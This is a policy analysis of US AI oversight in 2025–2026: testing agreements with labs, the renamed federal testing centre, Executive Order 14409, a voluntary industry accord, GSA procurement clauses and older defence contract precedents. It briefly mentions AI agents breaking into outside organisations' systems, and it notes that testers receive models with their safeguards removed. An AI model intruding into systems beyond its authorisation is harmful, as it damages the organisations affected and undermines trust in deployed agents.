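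The institute had also signed a memorandum with xAI under Biden but never announced it. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, revealed it on a podcast in March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*. By then the institute was bracing for cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting programme that Musk, xAI's owner, was running for Trump. It looked like an easy target because most of its staff were still on probation. Axios attributed its escape from the cuts to objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Testing also continued. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after the revocation, it mentioned tests by both the American and British institutes.

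In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also "renegotiated" its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST presented the other three agreements as new, although xAI had already signed one under Biden.

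Testers' access to models stayed broadly the same, with evaluations before release and further assessments afterwards, and may even have deepened. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

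The stated purpose of the agreements narrowed between 2024 and 2026. According to SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the partners were to study capabilities, risks and ways of reducing those risks in 2024. In 2026 they were to assess capabilities and advance "AI security". Under the new wording, research on making models safer could have shrunk or stopped even if every lab continued to give testers access. The government and the labs could change the terms without anyone else's approval, and the public learned of the change from an announcement about other companies.

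### The centre that does the testing

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so the announcement changed its tone more than its work. Axios found that the centre kept testing models, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for advice on deploying AI agents securely, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety towards acceleration.

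The second renaming had even less to do with testing. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Changes of leadership did more damage. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, then replaced him within days. Mitchell reports that Burns was still going through onboarding, and quotes an official saying only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before, which may have counted against Burns, but the Commerce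 Department did not give that as a reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the institute's acting director.

In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally and sharing its findings with other agencies.

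The pause in the reports has lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. The order's last fixed deadline passed on 1 August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money, both of which it has little of. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, though a bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million.

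| Feature | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Legal basis | A Commerce Department decision, with no statute | The same |
| Labs with agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI and, unannounced, xAI | The same three, plus Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release, on renegotiated terms |
| Published results | Joint reports with the UK on two American models | Halted since June 2026 |
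| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Budget | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year |

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking labs for early access to their models, about seventeen months after he revoked Biden's order. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a shift from a relatively free hand for technology firms to a more "custodial stance". Newsday reported that the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". No election had taken place between the revocation and the new order, so new information more likely caused the change. Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks.

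The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

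Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that offered three days would still be within the framework. An earlier draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also bars using this section to require a licence or any other permission to release a model, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Biden's order required developers to report, whereas Trump's is voluntary and covers a narrower danger.

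The testing centre has only a small place in this system. NIST's director takes part in consultations on the whole framework, but the order does not list NIST among the offices the NSA should consult about the threshold. Gizmodo reported that some officials believed the order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing. The NSA has cyber expertise that a civilian centre with $10 million cannot match. But the NSA also uses powerful models, reportedly including Mythos, so it may be judging the danger of models it hopes to use.

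In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres review the evaluations, since they already hold defence contracts and do not depend on the labs for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies cannot currently tell how to qualify. Outside review would take time and money, but a future administration could not quietly lower the standard without first overruling a second set of experts.

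A White House official said that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that a framework known only to the largest labs could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own laws.

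Secrecy also makes the framework easier to abandon. If officials later cut the review to a week or dropped a test, outsiders could not compare the new terms with the old ones. By contrast, critics of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could read its published clauses.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord whose steps were all for the companies to take. Each company was to put "robust internal controls" on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to review their findings. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that some of the companies were already doing some of this or had promised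 it before. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that he also called it "almost like a constitution". The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so much on AI companies to police themselves. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation.

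In October the administration assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its leaders warned labs that late reporting of incidents would "not be tolerated", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

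Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is building the system through which labs will report breaches, hacks and similar problems. A lab deciding how frankly to describe its failures will have to consider what the Pentagon might do with the information.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on several. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors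 have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates make the accord firmer than the 2023 pledges, because outsiders can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The timing also helps, because the labs promised these steps when public alarm was high and must take the first of them before it fades. An existing auditor or board committee will also be harder to drop than a plan to create one. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor and writes its own internal standards, so it could meet every deadline with weak controls and a lenient auditor.

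### The British institute

The UK's institute began similarly but has had a steadier history. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Like the US institute, it has no statutory basis, since it is part of the science ministry. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The US dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. Ministers also promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

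The UK AI Security Institute relies on labs to give it access to models voluntarily, and they were slow to do so. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not yet provided the early access they had agreed to at the Bletchley Park summit five months before. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested models jointly with its US counterpart. The institute has also continued to publish, including a December 2025 report that drew on its tests of more than 30 models.

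Labour had campaigned for stricter AI rules than the Conservatives wanted, so it had no reason to treat the institute as an opponent's project. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned against Biden's order. The British institute therefore survived a change of government between parties that agreed about it, a much easier test than the American institute faced. Money probably helped too, since an institute with eight times the budget can more easily hire people whose findings ministers and labs want.

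The British institute still depends on decisions made in Washington, because most of the labs it tests are American. In September 2026 the US government asked to test new models before the institute does. If labs agree, the institute could have less time to test a model before release, or could receive it only after American officials have finished. Executive Order 14409 already offers the US government access before "other trusted partners", and without published criteria it is unclear whether a foreign government's testers count among them. A testing arrangement that survives a change of government at home can still be weakened by another government's demand to test first.

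### Useful to each government, or only a shell?

The testing agreements may have survived because both sides kept gaining from them. The government learns about cyber and biological dangers that it could not easily measure without a lab's help, and the lab gets expert testing, early warnings and some goodwill. A lab with a testing agreement can also decide again with each new model whether to take part, whereas the lab in the worked example has to invest at the start.

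Suppose a lab values the benefits of a round of testing at 5 and the burden, in staff time and delay, at 3. The lab will agree every time, whoever is president, even if there is no penalty for refusing. If a rival is about to release first and the burden of delay rises to 6, the lab will cut the testing short without breaking any enforceable promise. Such an agreement can therefore survive an election and later fail because of commercial competition.

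The record since 2025 fits this explanation fairly well. The administration kept the agreements and signed up more labs, even though it had attacked its predecessor's AI policy. In June 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI, which it would have had little reason to do if it found the testing useless or threatening.

Those who think the agreements now exist only in name can cite almost everything except the centre's access to the labs' models. The centre has stopped publishing and has no permanent director, and the NSA makes the most important decision under the new order. Because the results are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are as thorough as they were in 2024, whether labs hand over their strongest models, or whether the centre has enough staff to use the agreements.

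Five labs have agreed to give the government access, so "shell" is too strong a word for that part of the agreements. But the usefulness explanation also accounts for much of what has been lost. The administration and the labs both benefit from private testing, while published results mainly help people who never signed the agreements, such as customers, rival developers, researchers and members of Congress. Officials could stop publishing reports without losing access to any models, and a lab whose model had done badly might have been relieved. For anyone who relied on those reports, the agreements have already failed, even if the government still tests models as well as ever.

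The administration has used compulsion as well as voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Labs that know the government may intervene in this way have a further reason to give its testers early access. They may therefore be cooperating partly out of fear of compulsion, and could cooperate less under a president who seemed unlikely to use it.

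## How US rules for buying AI changed from 2024 to 2026

The testing agreements involve a handful of labs, but almost every federal agency that uses or buys AI must follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB issued two AI memos under Biden in 2024, replaced both in April 2025 and added another that December. The replacements cover the same topics as the originals, so comparing them shows how the change of party affected each requirement. None of these memos governed the classified work in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the 2024 and April 2025 memos exclude national security systems.

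### From Biden's memos to Trump's

OMB's March 2024 memo, M-24-10, covered how agencies use AI and required extra safeguards for uses that affect people's safety or their rights, such as deciding who gets a benefit. Its September 2024 memo, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI. Three days after taking office, Trump ordered OMB to revise both memos, and on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying.

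| Requirement | Biden's memos, 2024 | Trump's memos, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Written impact assessment | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring during use | Required | Kept |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review or appeal for people affected | Required, with exceptions | Kept, with exceptions |
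| Finding and reducing discrimination by the system | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped as a separate practice |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Supplier training its models on non-public government data | Barred without the agency's consent | Still barred without consent |
| Protection against dependence on one supplier | Required | Kept |
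| Preference for American AI | None | Added |

Most of the safety practices remained under a new label. The largest loss was the set of duties on discrimination, although an effect on civil rights can still make a use "high-impact". Under both presidents, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular use, so the remaining requirements did not bind every system.

The change also delayed the practices that OMB kept. Agencies had to follow Biden's practices from 1 December 2024 unless they had an extension or a waiver, but the April 2025 memo gave them another year to put its own version in place. The buying rules in M-24-18 applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, and OMB replaced them only eleven days later.

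The practices that survived had support from both parties. In December 2020, late in his first term, Trump ordered agencies to list, monitor and test their uses of AI. Congress passed a law that month requiring OMB to issue guidance on AI, and in 2022 it made the lists a legal requirement. Any administration therefore has to give agencies some instructions, though OMB decides most of the detail. Agencies also have their own reasons to want a model that works, data that stays private and a supplier they can replace.

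In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04, which requires agencies to put these "unbiased AI principles" into contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, including their acceptable use policies. Both administrations wanted to control bias, but Biden's OMB was mainly concerned with systems that treat some groups of people worse than others, and Trump's with political slant in a model's answers.

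### The "any lawful" licence comes and goes

The General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a contract clause based on these instructions and released it on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had objected to the same condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

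The draft also said that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but it did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab would have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its own policy, but could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the model. The rule would have most affected separate filters, the kind of safeguard that OpenAI runs for the Pentagon.

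Another sentence would have required suppliers, at the government's request, to carry out "to the maximum extent possible" any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract. It would have had the opposite effect of a freezing clause, because a lab would have accepted in advance the policies of officials who might not yet be in office.

The draft let an agency and its supplier agree to revise several parts of the clause, including the licence, when the agency placed an order. This helped only suppliers who dealt with the government directly. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every provision.

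Suppliers objected, and GSA published a new draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Under the new draft, the government could use a system only for the purposes in its contract or order, and could use only the commercially available features it needed. However, suppliers lost the right to renegotiate parts of the clause with each order, and any adjustment needed a contracting officer's written permission.

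GSA released the final text at the end of September, probably without restoring either of the two terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, both compare the final text with the June draft in some detail, and neither reports that GSA restored them.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
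|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose | Purposes set in the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Supplier must ensure it | Replaced by "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
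| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Within seven days, with more leeway in emergencies | Within seven days |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Use American AI as much as possible | Looser rules for fully open models |

GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence while the Pentagon was still carrying out Hegseth's January instruction to put similar language into its contracts. The way the two agencies negotiated is a more likely cause than party politics, which cannot explain the difference because the same president was in charge of both. The Pentagon dealt with labs separately and could replace Anthropic with a rival that accepted its terms. GSA proposed one text to the whole industry and asked for comments, so suppliers could all object to the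 same sentence without first losing a contract to a competitor.

Suppliers did not get everything they asked for in public comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One objection was to the neutrality rule, which GSA had made stricter in June. GSA then removed most of the rule from the final text, and Tillipman responded with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

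### What the final clause lets the government do

The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is an important feature, and government data passes through the model. It takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. The March draft had a similar rule, which together with the "any lawful" licence would have overridden almost every limit a lab placed on lawful use. Without that licence, the clause overrides far fewer limits. It overrides terms that let a lab train on an agency's prompts, but if an agency buys a tool for summarising documents, the lab's ban on mass surveillance still stands because it doesn't conflict with the clause.

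The June wording still doesn't fully protect a lab's limits. It lets the contract or order define what the government may do, so if the final text keeps this wording, an agency could bring back the March licence for individual purchases by writing "any lawful purpose" into each order. The supplier could refuse such an order, which would put it in roughly the position Anthropic was in with the Pentagon.

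The right to suspend use became broader as other terms softened. Both drafts tied suspension to performance problems, but the final clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time". This could protect the public, since an official who discovers a dangerous fault could act without first proving a breach. It also gives officials an easy way to pressure a lab. GSA suspended Anthropic's models in February, and it could cite a contractual right for a similar suspension under the new clause. If a lab charges by usage, suspension could stop its income from the contract without the settlement payment that the government owes when it terminates a contract for convenience.

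The notice requirement is the clause's most direct safety condition on a lab. A supplier has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its output more biased, less truthful or less reliable. This helps an agency that tested one version of a model and then receives another. But the supplier initially decides whether a change is "material", and the government may hear about it only after the weaker version is in use. The supplier can make the change without consent and does not have to tell the public.

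The March draft would have given agencies more time to prepare. Suppliers would have had to make a reasonable effort to offer a new major version for 30 days of evaluation, or a minor version for 15 days, before withdrawing the old one. An agency could have used that time to look for the kind of hidden change that Emil Michael feared in Claude updates.

The cap on decommissioning costs limits what a supplier pays if the government ends an order because of the supplier's failure. Trump's July 2025 executive order called for suppliers to pay for removing a model that broke the neutrality rules. In March 2026 GSA set no cap. In June it told contracting officers to set one and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The final cap is 25 per cent of the affected order, so a supplier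 with a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million.

The supplier pays this money to the government. None of the published accounts describes a penalty that the government would pay to the supplier, so a lab that wants one to protect a safety condition must negotiate it separately.

Some of the old dispute over neutrality remains. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause's critics consider vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produce content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text still left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did. Officials could punish a lab for refusing a use and give the results of a bias test as the reason.

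### A rule that takes effect before the rulemaking

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, without formal rulemaking. It had named this option in June in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. GSA says a formal rulemaking will follow but has given no dates. Until then, the clause is policy that GSA can withdraw as easily as it issued it.

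Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, though they usually need the supplier's consent. GSA often makes such changes through a "mass modification", which offers the same amendment to every company on its main purchasing schedule. It planned to include the clause in a mass modification on 6 November. The law firm Bradley (2026), writing about the March draft, warned that suppliers had 60 days to respond and should negotiate before accepting, because accepting would probably waive their objections.

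A supplier can refuse new terms, but GSA can cancel a schedule contract at short notice, and the supplier would then lose access to many agencies at once. A lab that signed in 2025 could therefore face new terms in 2026 without any breach by the government. Refusing them would be harder for a lab that relies more on federal business.

The clause's legal basis is also easy to remove. An April memo from GSA (2026) on its rewrite of the procurement rules says a deviation may add language required by an executive order or an OMB memo. A new president could revoke the July 2025 order, OMB could withdraw M-26-04, and GSA could then rescind the clause, all without a vote in Congress. The clause would remain in signed contracts until they expired or the parties amended them.

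### The Pentagon's October guidance

The Pentagon took longer to act on the neutrality order. On 20 October 2026, fifteen months after Trump signed it, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent guidance to the military services and defence agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. Officials use one to choose how much information to demand from a supplier, another to ask bidders for it, and a third to write the resulting duties into the contract.

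Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. The guidance also allows for a reseller knowing less about a model than the lab that built it. An official could therefore ask for little when buying a low-risk tool and a lot when buying directly from a lab. None of the templates Harper describes covers surveillance or autonomous weapons, so they would not replace the limits in OpenAI's agreement.

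The guidance is in tension with Hegseth's January memo. OMB wants agencies to collect suppliers' acceptable use policies, while Hegseth wanted models free of usage policies that restrict lawful military work. An official could follow both by reading a lab's policy and then insisting on a contract that overrides it.

### Which requirements lasted

OMB replaced Biden's memos 73 days after Trump's inauguration but kept most of their safety practices, dropping the duties most closely tied to Biden's views on discrimination. GSA's March draft required suppliers to provide information for impact assessments, which M-24-10 required and M-25-21 kept. Requirements lasted when both parties had already supported them and when they helped agencies buy products that work. The rules don't show how agencies behave, since an agency can waive a practice or carry it out badly.

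Terms that only one side wanted changed much faster, even without an election. GSA proposed the "any lawful" licence and removed it 103 days later. It tightened the neutrality rule in June and loosened it by the end of September. No supplier lost a promised protection, because neither draft was ever in force. But a lab planning its next product would have seen three sets of terms in seven months.

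Whether a term survives the next administration will depend partly on whom it burdens. A lab can hold out for a term that protects it, but suppliers would gladly agree to delete the neutrality terms, which burden them. The seven-day notice also burdens the lab, which will have no reason to defend it if a future administration loses interest in whether a model's safeguards have weakened. The members of the public who benefit from the notice are not parties to the contract.

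## What past defence technology contracts show

GSA's clause became mandatory only in October 2026, so no later administration has had a chance to change it. Five older arrangements have longer records: contracts for a stealth aircraft and for cloud computing, an internal policy on autonomous weapons, a nuclear liability law and a set of limits on satellite imagery. They are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can show how an arrangement lasts or fails but not how often. In most of them, the supplier wasn't trying to restrain the government's own use of its product, whereas Anthropic was in 2026, as were Google employees in 2018 when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery programme.

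### The A-12 aircraft

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealthy carrier-based attack aircraft. The companies agreed to bear any costs above a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion. By 1990 the aircraft was overweight, late and far over budget, and the companies wanted easier terms. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused and cancelled the programme in January 1991, before the aircraft had flown. A new president from the same party had taken office since the signing, but Cheney was reacting to what the Pentagon had learned about the cost.

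The Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning that it blamed the contractors for failing to perform. If it had terminated for convenience, it would have owed them for work done, but a default let it demand back about $1.35 billion that it had advanced for work it never accepted. The companies sued, and in 1998 a trial judge awarded them $1.2 billion, but an appeals court overturned the award. Later rulings favoured the Navy, and with interest the companies faced a bill of up to $3 billion, according to the Bangor Daily News (2014). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The A-12, Settled At Last* (2014) recounts that each side stood to receive more than a billion dollars at some point in the dispute.

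The companies argued that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth from earlier secret aircraft. The government declared the relevant facts a state secret, so no court could test the argument. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously held that when secrecy blocks a plausible defence, a court should leave both sides where they stood on the day they filed suit. The Navy therefore could not reclaim its $1.35 billion, and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion. In January 2014 the companies settled by agreeing to provide $400 million in goods and services. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three Growler jets as part of its half, and General Dynamics gave a credit on a destroyer.

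The contract did not save the aircraft, but the government pursued its claim against the companies under four presidents. It persisted mainly because any administration that conceded would have given up more than a billion dollars. The Navy secretary said on settling that the litigation had "saved the Navy billions of dollars", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014). The claim also lasted because neither major party had a political reason to take the contractors' side.

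The secrecy ruling could make it hard for a lab to enforce a safety condition. To prove a breach on a classified network, the lab would need evidence of what the military asked the model to do, and the government could declare that evidence secret. If a court then left the money with whichever side held it, a lab suing for an unpaid penalty would get nothing. The lab would be better protected if it already held the money. For example, the government could pay a deposit at signing, which the lab would return if the contract ended without a breach. If the two sides disagreed about whether a breach had occurred, the government would have to sue to get the deposit back, and its claim might fail because of the same secrecy.

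Delay also weakens a penalty. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a payment of 80 that arrives in twenty years is worth about 30 today, roughly the same as the government's gain from breaking its promise in the worked example. Interest on awards under the Contract Disputes Act makes up for much of this loss in value. A lab with an OT agreement would have to negotiate a right to interest.

The choice between default and convenience now also matters for AI contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells national security agencies to end contracts "for default or for convenience" with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on. A lab that keeps to its signed terms has not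 defaulted, and a court would probably agree. But an agency could still declare a default and demand money from the lab, which might spend years proving that it owed nothing.

### From JEDI to JWCC

JEDI was a plan to put the Pentagon's classified and unclassified computing on one commercial cloud. The Pentagon chose Microsoft as the only supplier in October 2019. The deal was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon guaranteed only $1 million in orders.

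Amazon, which had lost the competition, sued. It alleged that Trump had pressed the Pentagon to choose Microsoft because he disliked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the Pentagon denied this (The Washington Times, 2021). In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract while the case continued. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, two months after the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

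A new administration had taken office between the award and the cancellation, but that probably explains only part of the decision. ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative* cites a New York Times report that Biden's officials reviewed the programme soon after taking office and concluded that the dispute had lasted so long that the system would be outdated as soon as it was deployed. The Pentagon's acting chief information officer, John Sherman, also said that users now needed several clouds, according to Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*. Officials who had not made the award could accept these reasons more easily than those who had defended it for two years. Cancelling was also easier because Microsoft had barely started work and expected a share of whatever came next. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported on the day of the cancellation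 that the Pentagon planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon.

In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), worth up to $9 billion in total. The four companies compete for individual orders. Microsoft lost its exclusive position but kept the Pentagon as a customer. The plan to buy commercial cloud services survived because the military needed them under any president. Having several suppliers made the new programme harder to stop, because a company that loses one order can bid for the next and has less reason to sue over the whole contract.

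That arrangement protects the programme better than it protects any supplier's terms. Suppose four labs could each do a job, and each has an even chance of refusing it on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is one in sixteen, so the government will find a willing supplier about 94 per cent of the time. Labs do influence each other, and a joint refusal would be harder to overcome. But in its memorandum, the White House complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several companies. If that policy succeeds, a single lab's refusal will matter less.

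### Directive 3000.09

Unlike a contract, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI cites in its agreement, gives outsiders no grounds to sue, and any defense secretary could have withdrawn it. The Obama administration issued the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Trump's first administration amended it in May 2017 but left it in force. The Biden administration replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the original approach.

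The directive lasted partly because it forbids so little. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". It defines them and requires proposals to build them to pass a demanding review by senior officials, unless an exemption applies. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Commanders also have reason to want such a review, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their troops. A secretary who withdrew the directive would have gained little and would have had to explain the decision to Congress and allies.

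The directive's vague wording may also have helped it survive. People who want tight human control and people who want fast development can both believe that it supports them, so neither group has pressed hard to remove it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. A lab that relied on the official's description could find that the text guarantees far less human control.

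Some of the directive's survival was luck. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this rule set the timing. The deadline fell under a president whose appointees liked the policy, but a less friendly administration could have used it to let the policy lapse. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change", and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw it as a clarification rather than a substantial change.

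Even a well-intentioned revision can change a text that others rely on. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "shall", which signals a legal duty, had become "will" throughout the provision on human judgment. A Pentagon official said the department was only following its style guide. That may well be true, but a supplier whose contract applied whichever version was current would have had no say in the new wording.

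Hegseth's deadline for updating the directive under the June 2026 memorandum passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say whether the update will loosen the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter published by his office against shorter testing and less human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The update could also widen the policy's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile.

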